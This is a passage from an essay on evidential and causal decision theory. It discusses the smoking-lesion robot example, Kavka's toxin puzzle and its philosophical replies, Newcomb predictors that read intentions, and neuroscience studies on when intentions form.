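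FDT avoids this by specifying the input. Yudkowsky and Soares analyse a lesion problem with two sets of preferences and treat the procedure as two functions, one for each set. For Demski's robots, the option would be that the procedure returns "smoke" when it has a smoke-lover's preferences. This is true of every robot's procedure or of none, so it is no evidence about a robot's type. A smoke-lover would value this option at −50 + 0.5 × 10 = −45, and the option of returning "abstain" at −50. An evidentialist could describe the options in the same way if she had probabilities for what the procedure returns.

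### Treutlein's reply

Johannes Treutlein replied to Demski with different payoffs, under which the same ignorance harms a causal agent. Neither smoke-lovers nor the other robots mind being destroyed. A smoke-lover gets 10 if it smokes and the hunter destroys it, −90 if it smokes and survives, and 0 if it abstains. The other robots get −100 from smoking and 0 from abstaining.

The other robots never have a reason to smoke, so according to Treutlein, a smoke-lover that follows EDT can infer that if it smokes, it is a smoke-lover and the hunter will destroy it. Smoking is then worth about 10, so the robot smokes, which is the better act. A causal agent keeps its initial probability of 0.5 and values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it abstains.

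Treutlein's result depends on an assumption about what smoke-lovers usually do. If both types smoked only in rare random trials, half of all smokers would be smoke-lovers. EDT would then also value smoking at −40 and recommend abstaining. Smoking is worth more than 0 only if over 90 per cent of smokers are smoke-lovers. As in the cosmic-ray case, the robot may expect smoking to turn out well or badly, and either expectation can be confirmed.

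A commenter defended the causal answer with a story about a magic sword that guides good people to heroic deeds but gives evil people a lifelong itch. Nobody in the story knows which kind of person they are, so someone who thinks that most people are evil should leave the sword alone. A good person might notice a warm feeling at the thought of using the sword, but Demski's robots lack this kind of extra information.

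Treutlein's diagnosis applies to both sets of payoffs. In Demski's calculation, a smoke-lover gives some probability to being an ordinary robot but multiplies that probability by a smoke-lover's utility. Treutlein thinks that a robot that does not know its preferences should use each type's utility for the case in which it belongs to that type:

V(a) = P(smoke-lover | a) × U₁(a) + P(other | a) × U₂(a),

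where U₁(a) is what a smoke-lover gets from a and U₂(a) is what an ordinary robot gets. With this formula, both types calculate the same values and so behave alike. Smoking is then no evidence of a robot's type, and with Demski's payoffs it is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5, compared with −50 for abstaining. Evidential and causal decision theory agree that every robot should smoke.

The disagreement disappears because the decision module no longer uses information that the belief module lacks. But ordinary robots now also smoke and lose 1 each, since they cannot rule out that they are smoke-lovers. Demski concedes that robots built to his specification are badly designed, and says he would like an example that does not depend on such a design.

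## Intentions that are rewarded or predicted in their own right

In most of the problems so far, an intention matters because of the act it leads to or because of what it indicates about the agent. Hedden's churchgoer was an exception, since she believed that God punishes the decision to stay at home. When somebody rewards an intention whether or not the agent carries it out, the intention and the act have different consequences by stipulation, even for an agent who never makes a mistake in carrying out an intention.

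### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a billionaire who offers an agent a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner, which she trusts completely, will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her bank account by ten tomorrow morning, hours before the time for drinking. She may then change her mind and keep the money without drinking the toxin.

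At first the agent plans to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning. But someone who plans to drop the intention does not intend to drink the toxin. Her son suggests that she give herself a reason to drink it, for instance by hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. Her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract rules out such incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. As midnight approaches, the agent grits her teeth and mutters that she will drink the toxin.

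Suppose a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $10,000, and that people who do not intend to drink never do. The night before, the news value of intending is

V(intend) = $1,000,000 − P(drink | intend) × $10,000.

Intending to drink the toxin is worth at least $990,000, while not intending to is worth nothing. Causal decision theory gives the same values, because the intention causes the payment. An evidentialist who ranks only overt acts has nothing to rank at midnight, because she cannot drink the toxin until the next day.

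An imperfect scanner would not change the ranking. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) models the offer with a fallible lie detector. Real lie detectors are currently estimated to be 70 to 80 per cent accurate. At 75 per cent, someone who intends to drink the toxin and does so can expect $740,000, while someone who merely claims to intend it can expect $250,000. Yet Wapner considers the action that comes out best in his model irrational, and the model therefore useless to a rational player.

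### Drinking as evidence of payment

By the afternoon the agent knows whether she has the money. If she has it, drinking has a news value of $990,000 and not drinking has one of $1,000,000. If she does not, the values are −$10,000 and zero. Under EDT, she should not drink in either case.

Now suppose she has not looked at her account. If she is certain she had the intention at midnight, she is also certain of the money, and drinking gives her no further evidence about it. But she may doubt whether her muttering amounted to an intention. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in her position had the intention, and that 300 of those 500 drink the toxin, along with 10 of the others.

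Of the 310 people who drink, 300 (0.968) have the money, compared with 200 (0.290) of the 690 who do not. Drinking therefore has a news value of about $958,000 and not drinking about $290,000, so EDT recommends drinking. It would recommend drinking whenever doing so raised the probability of payment by more than 0.01. Under causal decision theory, that probability stays at 0.5, so the expected value of drinking is $490,000 and that of not drinking is $500,000.

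Kavka saw the resemblance to Newcomb's problem. His agent hopes to learn that earlier recipients of the offer won the money if and only if they drank. A private investigator finds that she is the first to receive the offer or, in another version, that past winners drank less often than past losers. Suppose that 50 of 500 winners and 100 of 500 losers drank. Drinking would then be worth about $323,000 and not drinking about $529,000, so an evidentialist who relied on these records would not drink the toxin.

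Drinking would also stop being a sign of payment if all 1,000 people followed EDT and had the first set of figures, because they would all drink, including the 500 without the money.

An evidentialist might still try to win the prize by not checking her account. If she expects that drinking tomorrow will be evidence that she has won, she can expect to drink, and so perhaps she can sincerely intend to. But the more clearly she forms the intention, the more certain she will be tomorrow that she had it, and the less evidence drinking will add. Drinking would stay informative only if she forgot what she had intended, which the contract forbids.

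### Whether an agent can intend for a reward

Kavka thinks the agent either cannot form the intention or would find it extremely difficult. He regards an intention as a disposition to act that is based on reasons for acting, meaning features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. If an intention were instead an inner performance or a command to oneself, she could perform it at midnight. The million dollars gives her a reason to intend to drink but not a reason to drink. Similarly, he says, a large reward for believing that it is raining doesn't enable anyone to believe it, because beliefs depend on evidence.

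If he is right, V(intend) can be $990,000 or more without affecting what she should do. Hedden counts a decision as an option only if the agent can make it, and this agent can't. EDT would be assigning a high value to something that isn't one of her options, as it might to the hiker's lifting off into the sky.

Mele's *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (1992) questions whether the lack of a reason to drink is what prevents her from intending to. Mele imagines Ted, who is convinced that an evil genius will make him drink any non-fatal toxin that comes near him. When the billionaire makes him the offer, Ted reasons that he will be ill anyway, so he might as well intend to drink. With the earlier figures, intending to drink is worth $990,000 to him and not intending to is worth −$10,000.

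Ted has no more reason to drink than anyone else, but he expects to. Mele mentions a modest constraint on intending, that people cannot intend to do something they believe they won't, or probably won't, do. This would explain why Kavka's agent fails to form the intention and Ted may succeed. It also means the agent must give drinking a probability of at least one half once she has the intention, so the intentions open to her are worth at most $995,000.

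Ted's case is not conclusive, because he expects the genius to make him drink, and it is not obvious that he would then be drinking intentionally. Ted tries to answer this by observing that he never loses an intention without a reason to abandon it. He would gain nothing by abandoning this one, so he expects to carry it out himself. Mele points out that if Ted does drink intentionally, either people can act intentionally for no reason or Ted has a reason to drink.

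### Gauthier's case for drinking

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) accepts that a rational person can't intend to do something she expects to be irrational. But he thinks it would be rational to drink the toxin, so she can intend to drink it.

His argument begins with two farmers. One needs help with his harvest next week, and the other needs help a week later. The second farmer will help only if the first sincerely assures him that he will return the favour. But once the first farmer's crops are in, he would only lose by helping. He is about to retire to Florida, so his reputation doesn't matter, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. If he always does what will make his life go best from that moment on, he can't sincerely promise to help, and both farmers harvest alone.

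Gauthier concludes that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible. He proposes that somebody who has made a commitment should compare how well her life can go if she keeps it with how well she would have expected her life to go if she had made no commitment. If keeping it is at least as good, she should keep it. If it is worse, the commitment was foolish, and she should do whatever is now best.

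If an agent wins the million by intending to drink and then drinks, she is left with the equivalent of $990,000, counting the illness as a $10,000 loss. Without the commitment she would have had nothing, so by this test she should drink. If the scanner had failed to detect her intention, keeping the commitment would leave her $10,000 worse off than if she had never made it, so she could pour the toxin away. By the same test, an agent should not carry out a failed threat if doing so would leave her worse off than if she had never made it.

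Gauthier also imagines that she could win the prize by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth that would release the toxin in the morning. Most people would think a million dollars worth a miserable night and a day's illness. He argues that it must then be rational simply to make up one's mind to drink, which achieves the same result without the miserable night.

The comparison with the couch shows that being able to commit oneself would be useful, but not that there is any reason to drink once the money has arrived, since the strapped agent has no choice by then. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, identifies the general principle that this kind of argument needs: if it is rational to intend to do something in circumstances one foresees, it must be rational to do it when those circumstances arise. The obvious objection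 is that the prize justifies intending to drink but not drinking, which earns nothing.

Levy also considers whether the agent has promised herself to drink and so is obliged to. He replies that such a promise would serve only her own interests, and that by the afternoon she serves them better by breaking it. In his view, Gauthier has not ruled out that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Gauthier concedes that this position is consistent, but prefers an account on which rational deliberation does not defeat its own purpose.

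For an evidentialist, the dispute is partly about when the agent should calculate news value. In the afternoon, she knows that she has the million, so drinking has a lower news value than not drinking, whatever she intended. Gauthier compares the agent's whole course of action with the life she would have had without the commitment. An agent who chooses a policy before a blackmailer's message arrives, and keeps to it, makes a similar comparison. Conditioning on the intention at midnight is not enough to reach Gauthier's conclusion, because under EDT the agent should still reconsider the next day.

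### Bratman and Mintoff on keeping an intention

Bratman disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin puzzle. His *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* starts from the fact that people often settle on partial plans, fill them in over time and carry them out later. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote his "linking principle", which says that an agent who rationally settles on an intention will not suppose that she should abandon it when the time comes. Kavka's agent does suppose that she should abandon an intention to drink, so she cannot rationally settle on drinking. Gauthier also links rationally forming an intention to rationally carrying it out, but he infers that she should keep the intention.

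Alberts writes in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman rejects the two prevailing views of when to keep an intention. Resolution is too restrictive because it can prevent people from changing their choices when their preferences change. Sophistication cannot explain why people should sometimes keep to a plan even though they now prefer something else. Bratman's alternative is a No-Regret theory, under which it matters whether the agent would later regret abandoning the plan. A diner who resolves to stop after one glass of wine may want a second when the bottle comes round, but she will regret drinking it the next day. In the toxin puzzle, an agent who already has the million dollars will not regret pouring the toxin away.

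Habit doesn't give Kavka's agent another way to keep the intention. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, argues that people can be rational in carrying out a plan without reconsidering it if they have good habits about when to reconsider. He restricts this argument to avoid "rule-worship", which is keeping to a useful rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better. Kavka's agent has all morning to think about the toxin, so she can see that not drinking it would be better. Bales's rule for reconsidering intentions doesn't help her either, because she never thought she would lose anything by dropping the intention after midnight.

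Mintoff, in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* (2002), is more sympathetic to the idea that an intention can itself be a reason. He begins with an example from Sobel. Somebody offers you a nickel now if you now intend to hand over a red pencil in five minutes, and doesn't care whether you do it. A rational person could apparently form this intention and get the nickel. But rational people do not intend to act irrationally, so handing over the pencil must have become rational, even though it is a slight bother and earns nothing more.

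Sobel suggested that a person might make an irrevocable decision that left her unable to do anything else. He compared this to handcuffing herself to the stove to avoid answering the door. Mintoff replies that someone in handcuffs may still desperately want to answer the door and cannot reconsider, so her inability to move is not an intention.

Sobel also suggested that people may value steadfastness. EDT can include this in the agent's utilities. If keeping her resolution is worth $12,000 to Kavka's agent, then once she has received the money, drinking is worth $1,002,000 and not drinking is worth $1,000,000. She should drink, and since she can foresee this, she can intend to drink.

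Mintoff objects that a preference for steadfastness, or doing what one intended, would make people too slow to change their minds. He considers a driver who picks arbitrarily between two routes to San Francisco that seem equally good. She then learns that the other route is slightly more convenient and that switching has no drawbacks. She ought to switch, but a strong enough preference for steadfastness would keep her on the first route. Steadfastness is therefore not a good general explanation of how intentions work, although a person who values it that much would still have a reason to drink the toxin.

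After rejecting these explanations, Mintoff concludes that the idea that intentions are reasons in their own right deserves investigation. He does not develop the idea there, and Sobel regarded it as close to magic. Such reasons have no role in EDT. Once the agent knows what she intended and that she has the money, drinking differs in value from not drinking only because it would make her ill, unless she cares about keeping her resolutions.

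### Intentions in a decision tree

van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, extend standard decision theory to cover intentions with effects of their own, which they call autonomous consequences. The standard theory assigns a payoff to each complete course of events h. They assign one to each pair of a course of events and the plan p that the agent was following. The expected value of a plan is then

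EV(p) = Σ P(h | p) × ρ(h, p),

where ρ is the new payoff function. An intention has effects of its own if ρ(h, p) differs from ρ(h, p′) for two plans that lead to the same course of events.

In an example from Bratman, two pilots drop bombs that kill the children in a school. Terror Bomber intends to kill the children to frighten the enemy. Strategic Bomber intends to destroy the munitions plant next door and knows that the children will die. They cause the same deaths, but Terror Bomber is more likely to face prosecution for war crimes.

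Van Hees and Roy distinguish the plans by adding a chance event at the start of the tree that determines whether the children are in the school. Terror Bomber plans to bomb only if they are, and Strategic Bomber plans to bomb either way. If the children are there, both pilots drop their bombs, but their payoffs differ because their plans differ. An evidentialist who conditioned only on dropping the bombs would average over the two plans and give both pilots the same risk of prosecution.

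The toxin puzzle needs a further change, because the agent has to decide whether to form an intention. Van Hees and Roy therefore treat forming the intention to drink as a move in the tree, followed by a choice between drinking and not drinking. The plan with the highest payoff is to form the intention and then not drink. But they also require consistency, so an agent who plans to form the intention to drink must also plan to drink. No plan can both satisfy this requirement and maximise the payoff.

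They prove that such conflicts can arise in any tree where an agent can form an intention to do one thing and later do something else. To construct one, they assign a payoff of 1 to courses of events in which the agent forms the intention and then does the other thing, and 0 to the rest.

An evidentialist who conditions on whole plans has to decide whether an inconsistent plan is an option. If it is, the best plan is to intend to drink and then not drink, which is worth $1,000,000. If it is not, the best plan is the one Gauthier recommends, to intend to drink and then drink, which is worth $990,000. The formula for news value does not determine whether inconsistent plans are options, and once the agent has the money, the formula gives her no reason to complete the plan.

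### Two kinds of predictor

The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem if the predictor responds to what the agent intends. Suppose she forms an intention in the evening and chooses her boxes the next morning. One possible predictor, an intention-reader, examines her brain at midnight and puts the million in the opaque box if it finds that she intends to take only that box. Another, a movement-forecaster, decides before the evening whether to put the million there, based on which boxes it expects her to carry away, allowing for any change of mind. Whether or not she keeps to her intention, the intention-reader is right about what she intends 99 per cent of the time, and the movement-forecaster is equally reliable about which boxes she takes.

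Suppose one in five people who intend to take one box change their minds and take both, while everyone who intends to take both does so. EDT gives the following values.

| | Intention-reader | Movement-forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Evening: intend to take one box | $990,200 | $794,200 |
| Evening: intend to take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Morning, after intending one box: take one | $990,000 | $990,000 |
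| Morning, after intending one box: take both | $991,000 | $11,000 |

If the predictor reads the agent's intention, EDT recommends intending to take one box and then taking both. The agent already knows what she intended, so her movement gives no further evidence about the million, and changing her mind gains her another $1,000. If the predictor forecasts her movement instead, EDT recommends intending to take one box and taking it. Changing her mind would then be strong evidence that the million is missing, because the predictor has probably foreseen the change.

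The intention-reader therefore gives an evidentialist another toxin puzzle, in which giving up $1,000 takes the place of getting ill. If she is certain that she will remember her intention and follow EDT in the morning, she expects to take both boxes. If people can't intend what they expect not to do, she can't intend to take one box and will probably leave with only $1,000. With the movement-forecaster, she expects one box to still look better in the morning, so she can form the intention to take it and keep that intention, and she will probably leave with the million.

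Causal decision theory gives the same advice as EDT about the intention-reader, because the agent's intention at midnight helps to determine what is in the box and her movement in the morning does not. The two theories disagree about the movement-forecaster, who has already filled the box by the evening. In that case, a causalist would intend to take both boxes and would take them. The theories also disagree, as they do in Newcomb's problem, if the intention-reader predicts the agent's intention before she has formed it.

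EDT's advice about the intention-reader would change if the agent forgot what she had intended. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people intended to take one box, and that 400 of them do so while the other 100 take both. Everyone who takes one box intended to, so taking one is worth $990,000. Of the 600 people who take both, about 104 would find the million, so taking both is worth about $174,000. Under EDT, an agent who cannot remember her intention should therefore take one box, for the same reason that an agent unsure of her payment should drink the toxin.

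Viger, Hoefer and Viger defend taking one box by arguing that a rational person's intentional states are coherent over time. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which has to include a follow-through even though the ball has already gone. On their view, the agent's choice is part of an extended process that also explains the prediction, so the standard argument for taking both boxes is mistaken. The comparison explains why someone who plans to switch may fail to form the right intention, just as a golfer who plans to stop her arm may spoil the shot. But it gives the agent less reason to follow through if she has already formed the intention and can still change her mind without penalty.

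An agent may not know whether she faces an intention-reader or a movement-forecaster. Records of people who did what they intended would not help her tell, because with either predictor 99 per cent of those who took one box found the million, and 1 per cent of those who took both did. She would need records of people who intended to take one box but then took both. With an intention-reader, 99 per cent of them would have found the million, compared with only 1 per cent with a movement-forecaster.

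## How deliberation passes into an intention in a real agent

A predictor who examines an agent's brain at midnight can read her intention only if the agent already has one. So far we have assumed that deliberation ends at a definite moment and that the intention exists from then on. An evidentialist who conditions on "I have decided to smoke" assumes this too. Philosophers of action and neuroscientists have both looked for this moment, and they disagree about when it occurs and whether every intention begins at such a moment.

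### Settling the question

For Bratman, an intention settles the question of what to do and resists reconsideration. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) applies his work to the design of artificial agents and describes how an intention affects later thinking by raising new problems and ruling out options that conflict with it. A smoker who intends to give up at Easter has to work out what to do with her remaining cigarettes, and she no longer considers stocking up for the summer. These effects show over days or weeks. She may clearly have the intention on Tuesday even if nobody could say exactly when on Monday she acquired it.

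In a passage quoted in Shepherd's *Deciding as Intentional Action* (2014), Mele describes deciding to do something as actively forming an intention to do it, in a momentary act. Deliberation comes before this act and is not part of it, while the intention arises in the act itself. If Mele is right, "she decides to smoke" is a good candidate for the A in P(O | A), because it describes one event at one time.

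Many philosophers also think that people decide things intentionally, but Shepherd points out a difficulty. When the basketball player Magic Johnson took a hook shot in the 1987 finals, his intention to take it guided his arm. But moments earlier he had decided not to shoot from further out, without any prior intention to decide that. At most he intended to decide what to do, and that intention could not guide him to one answer over another. Hugh McCann replies that a decision is intentional in itself and needs no earlier intention. Galen Strawson thinks that most decisions are a kind of rational reflex. Wayne Wu thinks that they are the automatic end of deliberation, an extended activity that the agent does control.

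Shepherd defends the view that decisions are intentional by comparing them to the movements of a skilled dancer. The dancer doesn't plan each swivel of her hips, but her general intention to dance and her attention to the music produce each one. Similarly, a person who intends to decide what to do attends to a plan, recognises that it is good enough and forms the intention to carry it out.

EDT is compatible with either side of this dispute. It requires an option to depend on the agent's beliefs and desires, and even a rational reflex meets that requirement. The dispute matters more for Eells's defence of EDT, which assumes that a hidden cause makes a rational person smoke only by making smoking seem best to her. Some philosophers think that people can judge it best to abstain and still intentionally decide to smoke. If a lesion caused this kind of weakness, an agent's decision could be evidence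 of the lesion even after she had taken her beliefs and desires into account.

People also acquire intentions without deciding anything. According to Shepherd, this typically happens when they are not uncertain about what to do. Someone who lights a cigarette with her coffee every morning need not decide to light today's. A judgement about what is best can also produce an intention by default if the person has no competing motive.

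This can change the advice in case one of the lesion example, where 160 of the 320 smokers have the lesion. Suppose that 150 of the smokers with the lesion and 60 of those without it smoke out of habit, and that all 680 abstainers decide to abstain. Then only 110 people decide to smoke, and 10 of them have the lesion. Deciding to smoke has a news value of −9.1 + 10 = 0.9, compared with −5.9 for deciding to abstain, so EDT recommends deciding to smoke. If the agent conditions on the physical act instead, the values are still −40 for smoking and −5.9 for abstaining. In this version, deliberating at all is good news, since most people with the lesion smoke out of habit without deliberating.

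### Timing the urge to move

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) tried to measure when people become aware of an intention. They asked students to flex the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, the student reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that builds up before voluntary movements.

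The signal is too faint to read reliably from a single movement, so the researchers averaged it over 40 movements at a time, and they obtained results from five students. When the students reported no planning, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the average reported time of wanting to move. In series where they had planned some movements, it began about 800 milliseconds before that time. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin to initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision.

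The students had agreed to flex their wrists when they sat down, and only the timing remained open, so the result does not show when they formed the intention to flex. Libet and colleagues also told them to let the urge "appear on its own", which left them little to deliberate about. The researchers offered them the words "urge", "intention" and "decision", but the students usually chose "wanting" or "urge". An urge is not yet a commitment, and the students sometimes noticed one that they did not act on. Three also reported a few movements that surprised them because they had felt no urge. An agent who conditioned on a felt urge would misclassify both kinds of case.

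Later studies found signals that began even earlier. In 2008, Soon and colleagues published a well-known study on predicting a choice from brain scans. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) review this research in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* and say that neural correlates of a decision can appear seconds before people report having decided. *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation*, a brain-scanning study from 2017, found activity building up in sensory, association and motor areas several seconds before movement. But activity that precedes a choice, or even predicts it better than chance, need not be a decision, since it may be a leaning that the person could still reverse.

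### Noise and thresholds

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, explain the readiness potential without an early decision. In their model, a quantity x fluctuates in the brain, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. In each short interval Δt, x changes by

(I − kx)Δt + noise,

where I is a constant push towards moving and k is the rate at which x leaks away. With their values of 0.11 for I and 0.5 for k, x would settle at 0.22 if there were no noise. The threshold is 0.298, so the person moves only when random fluctuations carry x the rest of the way.

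If researchers line up many such fluctuations at the moment of crossing and average them, the average climbs steadily towards the threshold, because x is usually already high shortly before it crosses. The researchers never see the occasions when x rose and fell back, because no movement followed. Schurger and colleagues fitted the model's parameters to how long people waited before moving, and with the same parameters the model closely reproduced the readiness potential of 14 people.

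In some trials, a click told people to move at once. This tested a new prediction, that people would respond faster if x was already high by chance. As predicted, the voltage was more negative before the fastest third of responses than before the slowest third, even in the half-second before the click, when nobody could know it was coming.

On this account, the commitment to move now comes when x crosses the threshold, roughly 150 milliseconds before the movement, so the early part of the readiness potential is not an intention. People reported feeling the urge to move at about the time of the crossing, on average 152 milliseconds before the movement. They may still be able to stop after the crossing. Schurger and colleagues compare it to tipping the first in a row of dominoes when someone could still remove one further along.

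The model has a sharp moment of commitment because its designers gave it a threshold, and a good fit does not prove that the brain has one. According to *Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025), Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) objected in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* that a signal rising in a straight line, at a rate that varies from trial to trial, can account for many of the same findings. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, compared people who chose when to skip a trial with people who skipped on instruction. Brain activity became more uniform before the self-chosen skips, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. The noise model could reproduce this only with the added assumption that the noise diminishes before a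 movement.

There may also be more than one threshold. As Gavenas and colleagues describe it, an extension of the model in Schurger (2018), *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, includes a lower value of x that triggers an intention to move. A fluctuation could then produce an intention but fade before producing a movement.

A threshold would give a hidden cause another way to affect behaviour. Suppose a lesion lowered the threshold from 0.298 to 0.2 and changed nothing else. Starting from zero, x would then cross it in just under five seconds, even without noise. Of two people with the same beliefs and desires, the one with the lesion would tend to move sooner. How quickly an agent reached for a cigarette would therefore be evidence about the lesion, even if she knew her own beliefs and desires perfectly.

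### Asking people whether they are preparing

Some experimenters interrupt people instead of asking them to remember a clock position. Gavenas and colleagues told 24 students to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds, but to hold still if they heard a tone. They then asked whether the student had been preparing to move when the tone sounded. The students answered yes after 27 per cent of the tones and no after 40 per cent, and were unsure after 9 per cent. After the other 24 per cent, they pressed the key too soon to have been able to stop.

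Gavenas and colleagues analysed recordings from 20 students. The readiness potential before the tone was no stronger when the students said yes than when they said no, and the data were about 11 times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one. The readiness potential was stronger before the presses that the students couldn't stop. Earlier experiments had linked it to awareness of preparing, but Gavenas and colleagues think those experiments mixed these unstoppable movements with the others. A different signal, a drop in certain brain rhythms over the motor cortex, tended to accompany the answer yes, although one of the two statistical tests was inconclusive.

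The best-fitting model that Gavenas and colleagues tried combined accumulating noise with reports that depended on whether x rose or fell in the 200 milliseconds after the tone. If this is correct, people's answers about their earlier state depend partly on what happens after the tone interrupts them. Gavenas and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may instead rely on a signal unrelated to the readiness potential. The two methods of dating intentions also give different times. People who use the clock usually place the intention about 200 milliseconds before the movement, while an earlier method using interruptions placed it one to two seconds before.

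### Choices that matter

Unlike smoking or taking boxes, flexing a wrist in a laboratory has almost no consequences. Maoz and colleagues therefore compared choices that had consequences with choices that had almost none. They asked people to rate 50 charities, then showed them pairs and told them to press a left or right key as soon as they had decided. In some blocks, the chosen charity could win a real donation of $1,000. In others, the two charities would each receive $500 if the pair won, whichever key the person pressed.

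The 18 people in the analysis took an average of 2.33 seconds over the consequential choices and 0.99 seconds over the arbitrary ones. Their consequential choices matched their earlier ratings 91 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the arbitrary ones. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent, or at least much weaker, before the consequential ones. A later signal of motor preparation was the same for both.

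This is a good reason not to apply Libet's timings to decisions about smoking. However, the experiment does not show when the consequential decisions were made, because Maoz and colleagues deliberately left out Libet's clock. They don't claim that such decisions have no earlier neural causes, only that the readiness potential is not a general sign of them. In their model, the values of the options drive consequential choices, and noise drives arbitrary ones.

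The result also matters for a predictor in Newcomb's problem who relies on brain recordings. With the usual payoffs, an evidentialist would take one box even if the predictor was right only 55 per cent of the time. But an experimenter who could predict arbitrary key presses this well might do no better than chance at predicting whether people will take one box or both when a million dollars is at stake.

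### Commitment by degrees

Burnston doubts that neuroscience will find a single point at which a decision becomes an instruction to the muscles. His *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action* criticises the standard picture, in which a reasoning system produces an intention and a motor system carries it out. Researchers have found plans, goals and similar states in many parts of the brain and at many times before an action. An intention to grasp an ice cream also leaves open which of many possible grips the hand will use.

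Burnston prefers a model in which perception suggests several actions at once and these compete until one passes a threshold. Explicit reasoning biases the competition but does not determine its result. He concludes that several states have some claim to be called intentions, but that none does everything philosophers expect of an intention.

Commitment can also grow as an agent narrows her options. Rao and Georgeff represent the future as a branching tree and an intention as the branches that remain after pruning. Their example is a politician who can run for the House or the Senate, or retire. He doesn't seriously consider retiring, but he hasn't decided whether to commission an opinion poll or which seat to contest. He is already committed to staying in politics but not to either seat, so "he has decided to run" is partly true of him.

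If commitment grows gradually, "I have decided to smoke" doesn't become true at an exact moment, and the evidence it provides may depend on which moment we choose. Suppose that 200 people in 1,000 have the lesion, which affects their first leanings. Of those 200, 160 lean towards smoking, as do 160 of the 800 without the lesion. By the time everybody has settled, four in ten people in each group have switched from their first leaning. Half of the people with the lesion who settled on abstaining then smoke anyway, because of the lesion.

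Of the 464 people who settle on smoking, 112 have the lesion. Of the 536 who settle on abstaining, 88 have it, and 44 of those 88 smoke anyway. In total, 508 people smoke, including 156 with the lesion. If cancer is worth −100 and a cigarette 10, the news values are as follows.

| What she conditions on | Lesion, given smoking | Lesion, given abstaining | V of smoking | V of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
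| First leaning | 0.5 | 0.059 | −43 | −1.7 |
| Settled intention | 0.241 | 0.164 | −14.1 | −15.6 |
| Movement | 0.307 | 0.089 | −20.7 | −8.9 |

EDT favours smoking only if the agent conditions on the settled intention. She can dismiss the first row, because a first leaning is where her deliberation starts, not something she selects by deliberating. But the boundary between leaning and settling is still a problem.

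Suppose we count people as having decided slightly earlier, when one in ten of them will still change their minds. This is a reasonable use of "decided", since people sometimes go back on their decisions. Then 455 people have decided to smoke, 115 of them with the lesion, and 545 have decided to abstain, 85 of them with the lesion. Deciding to smoke now has a news value of about −16.1 and deciding to abstain about −13.9, so EDT recommends deciding to abstain. The earlier decision to smoke is slightly stronger evidence of the lesion than the later one, and it makes it less certain that the person will smoke.

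The exact boundary between deliberation and intention doesn't matter if the agent knows which way she first leaned. Among people who leaned towards smoking, half have the lesion whatever they later settle on, so settling on smoking is worth −40 and settling on abstaining −47.5. Among those who leaned towards abstaining, the values are 4.1 and −5.6. Settling on smoking is better in both groups, and it would still be better if we counted the decision from the earlier point. But she has to identify her leaning correctly, and people may not do this reliably if their reports of preparing to move depend on what happens after someone asks them.

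### Whether decision theory can ignore the process

A decision theorist might reply that her theory identifies the best option, and that how a real agent moves from deliberation to intention is not her concern. She may describe an agent who decides instantly, much as a physicist describes a surface without friction. Rao and Georgeff observe that classical decision theory presupposes an ideal agent who weighs every alternative before deciding. They think real agents seldom meet this standard, and they want a theory for agents who must act while still thinking. But a standard can be useful for judging decisions even if nobody deliberates in the way it describes.

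Acts can be vague too, so an evidentialist cannot escape vagueness by conditioning on them. Someone who takes one puff and puts the cigarette out has neither clearly smoked nor clearly abstained. An evidentialist could also use Schwarz's control states, which need not correspond to any moment that the agent notices. In many problems, the choice of boundary makes no difference. In case one of the lesion example, nobody switches sides between first leaning towards or against smoking and acting, so all three stages provide the same evidence.

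The idealisation is harder to defend when people change their minds or the lesion overrides them. An ideal agent who decides instantly and never slips has no reason to distinguish her decision from her movement. But she gets her probabilities from people who do waver and slip. If she looks up how many smokers have the lesion, she finds 156 of 508, a figure that includes 44 people who had decided to abstain. That figure does not apply to someone who always does what she decides. To find the right figure, she has to know how the people in the survey came to smoke, which the idealisation leaves out.

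## Whether a deliberating agent can give her own act a probability

An agent who has found the right survey figures must still apply them to herself while she makes up her mind. P(cancer | she smokes) is defined as a ratio with P(she smokes) as its denominator, so she needs a probability for her own smoking. Spohn and the philosopher Isaac Levi denied that she has one. They thought an agent cannot predict her own act while deliberating over it, a view known as "deliberation crowds out prediction". If they are right, the ratio is undefined for every option she is considering.

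### The betting argument

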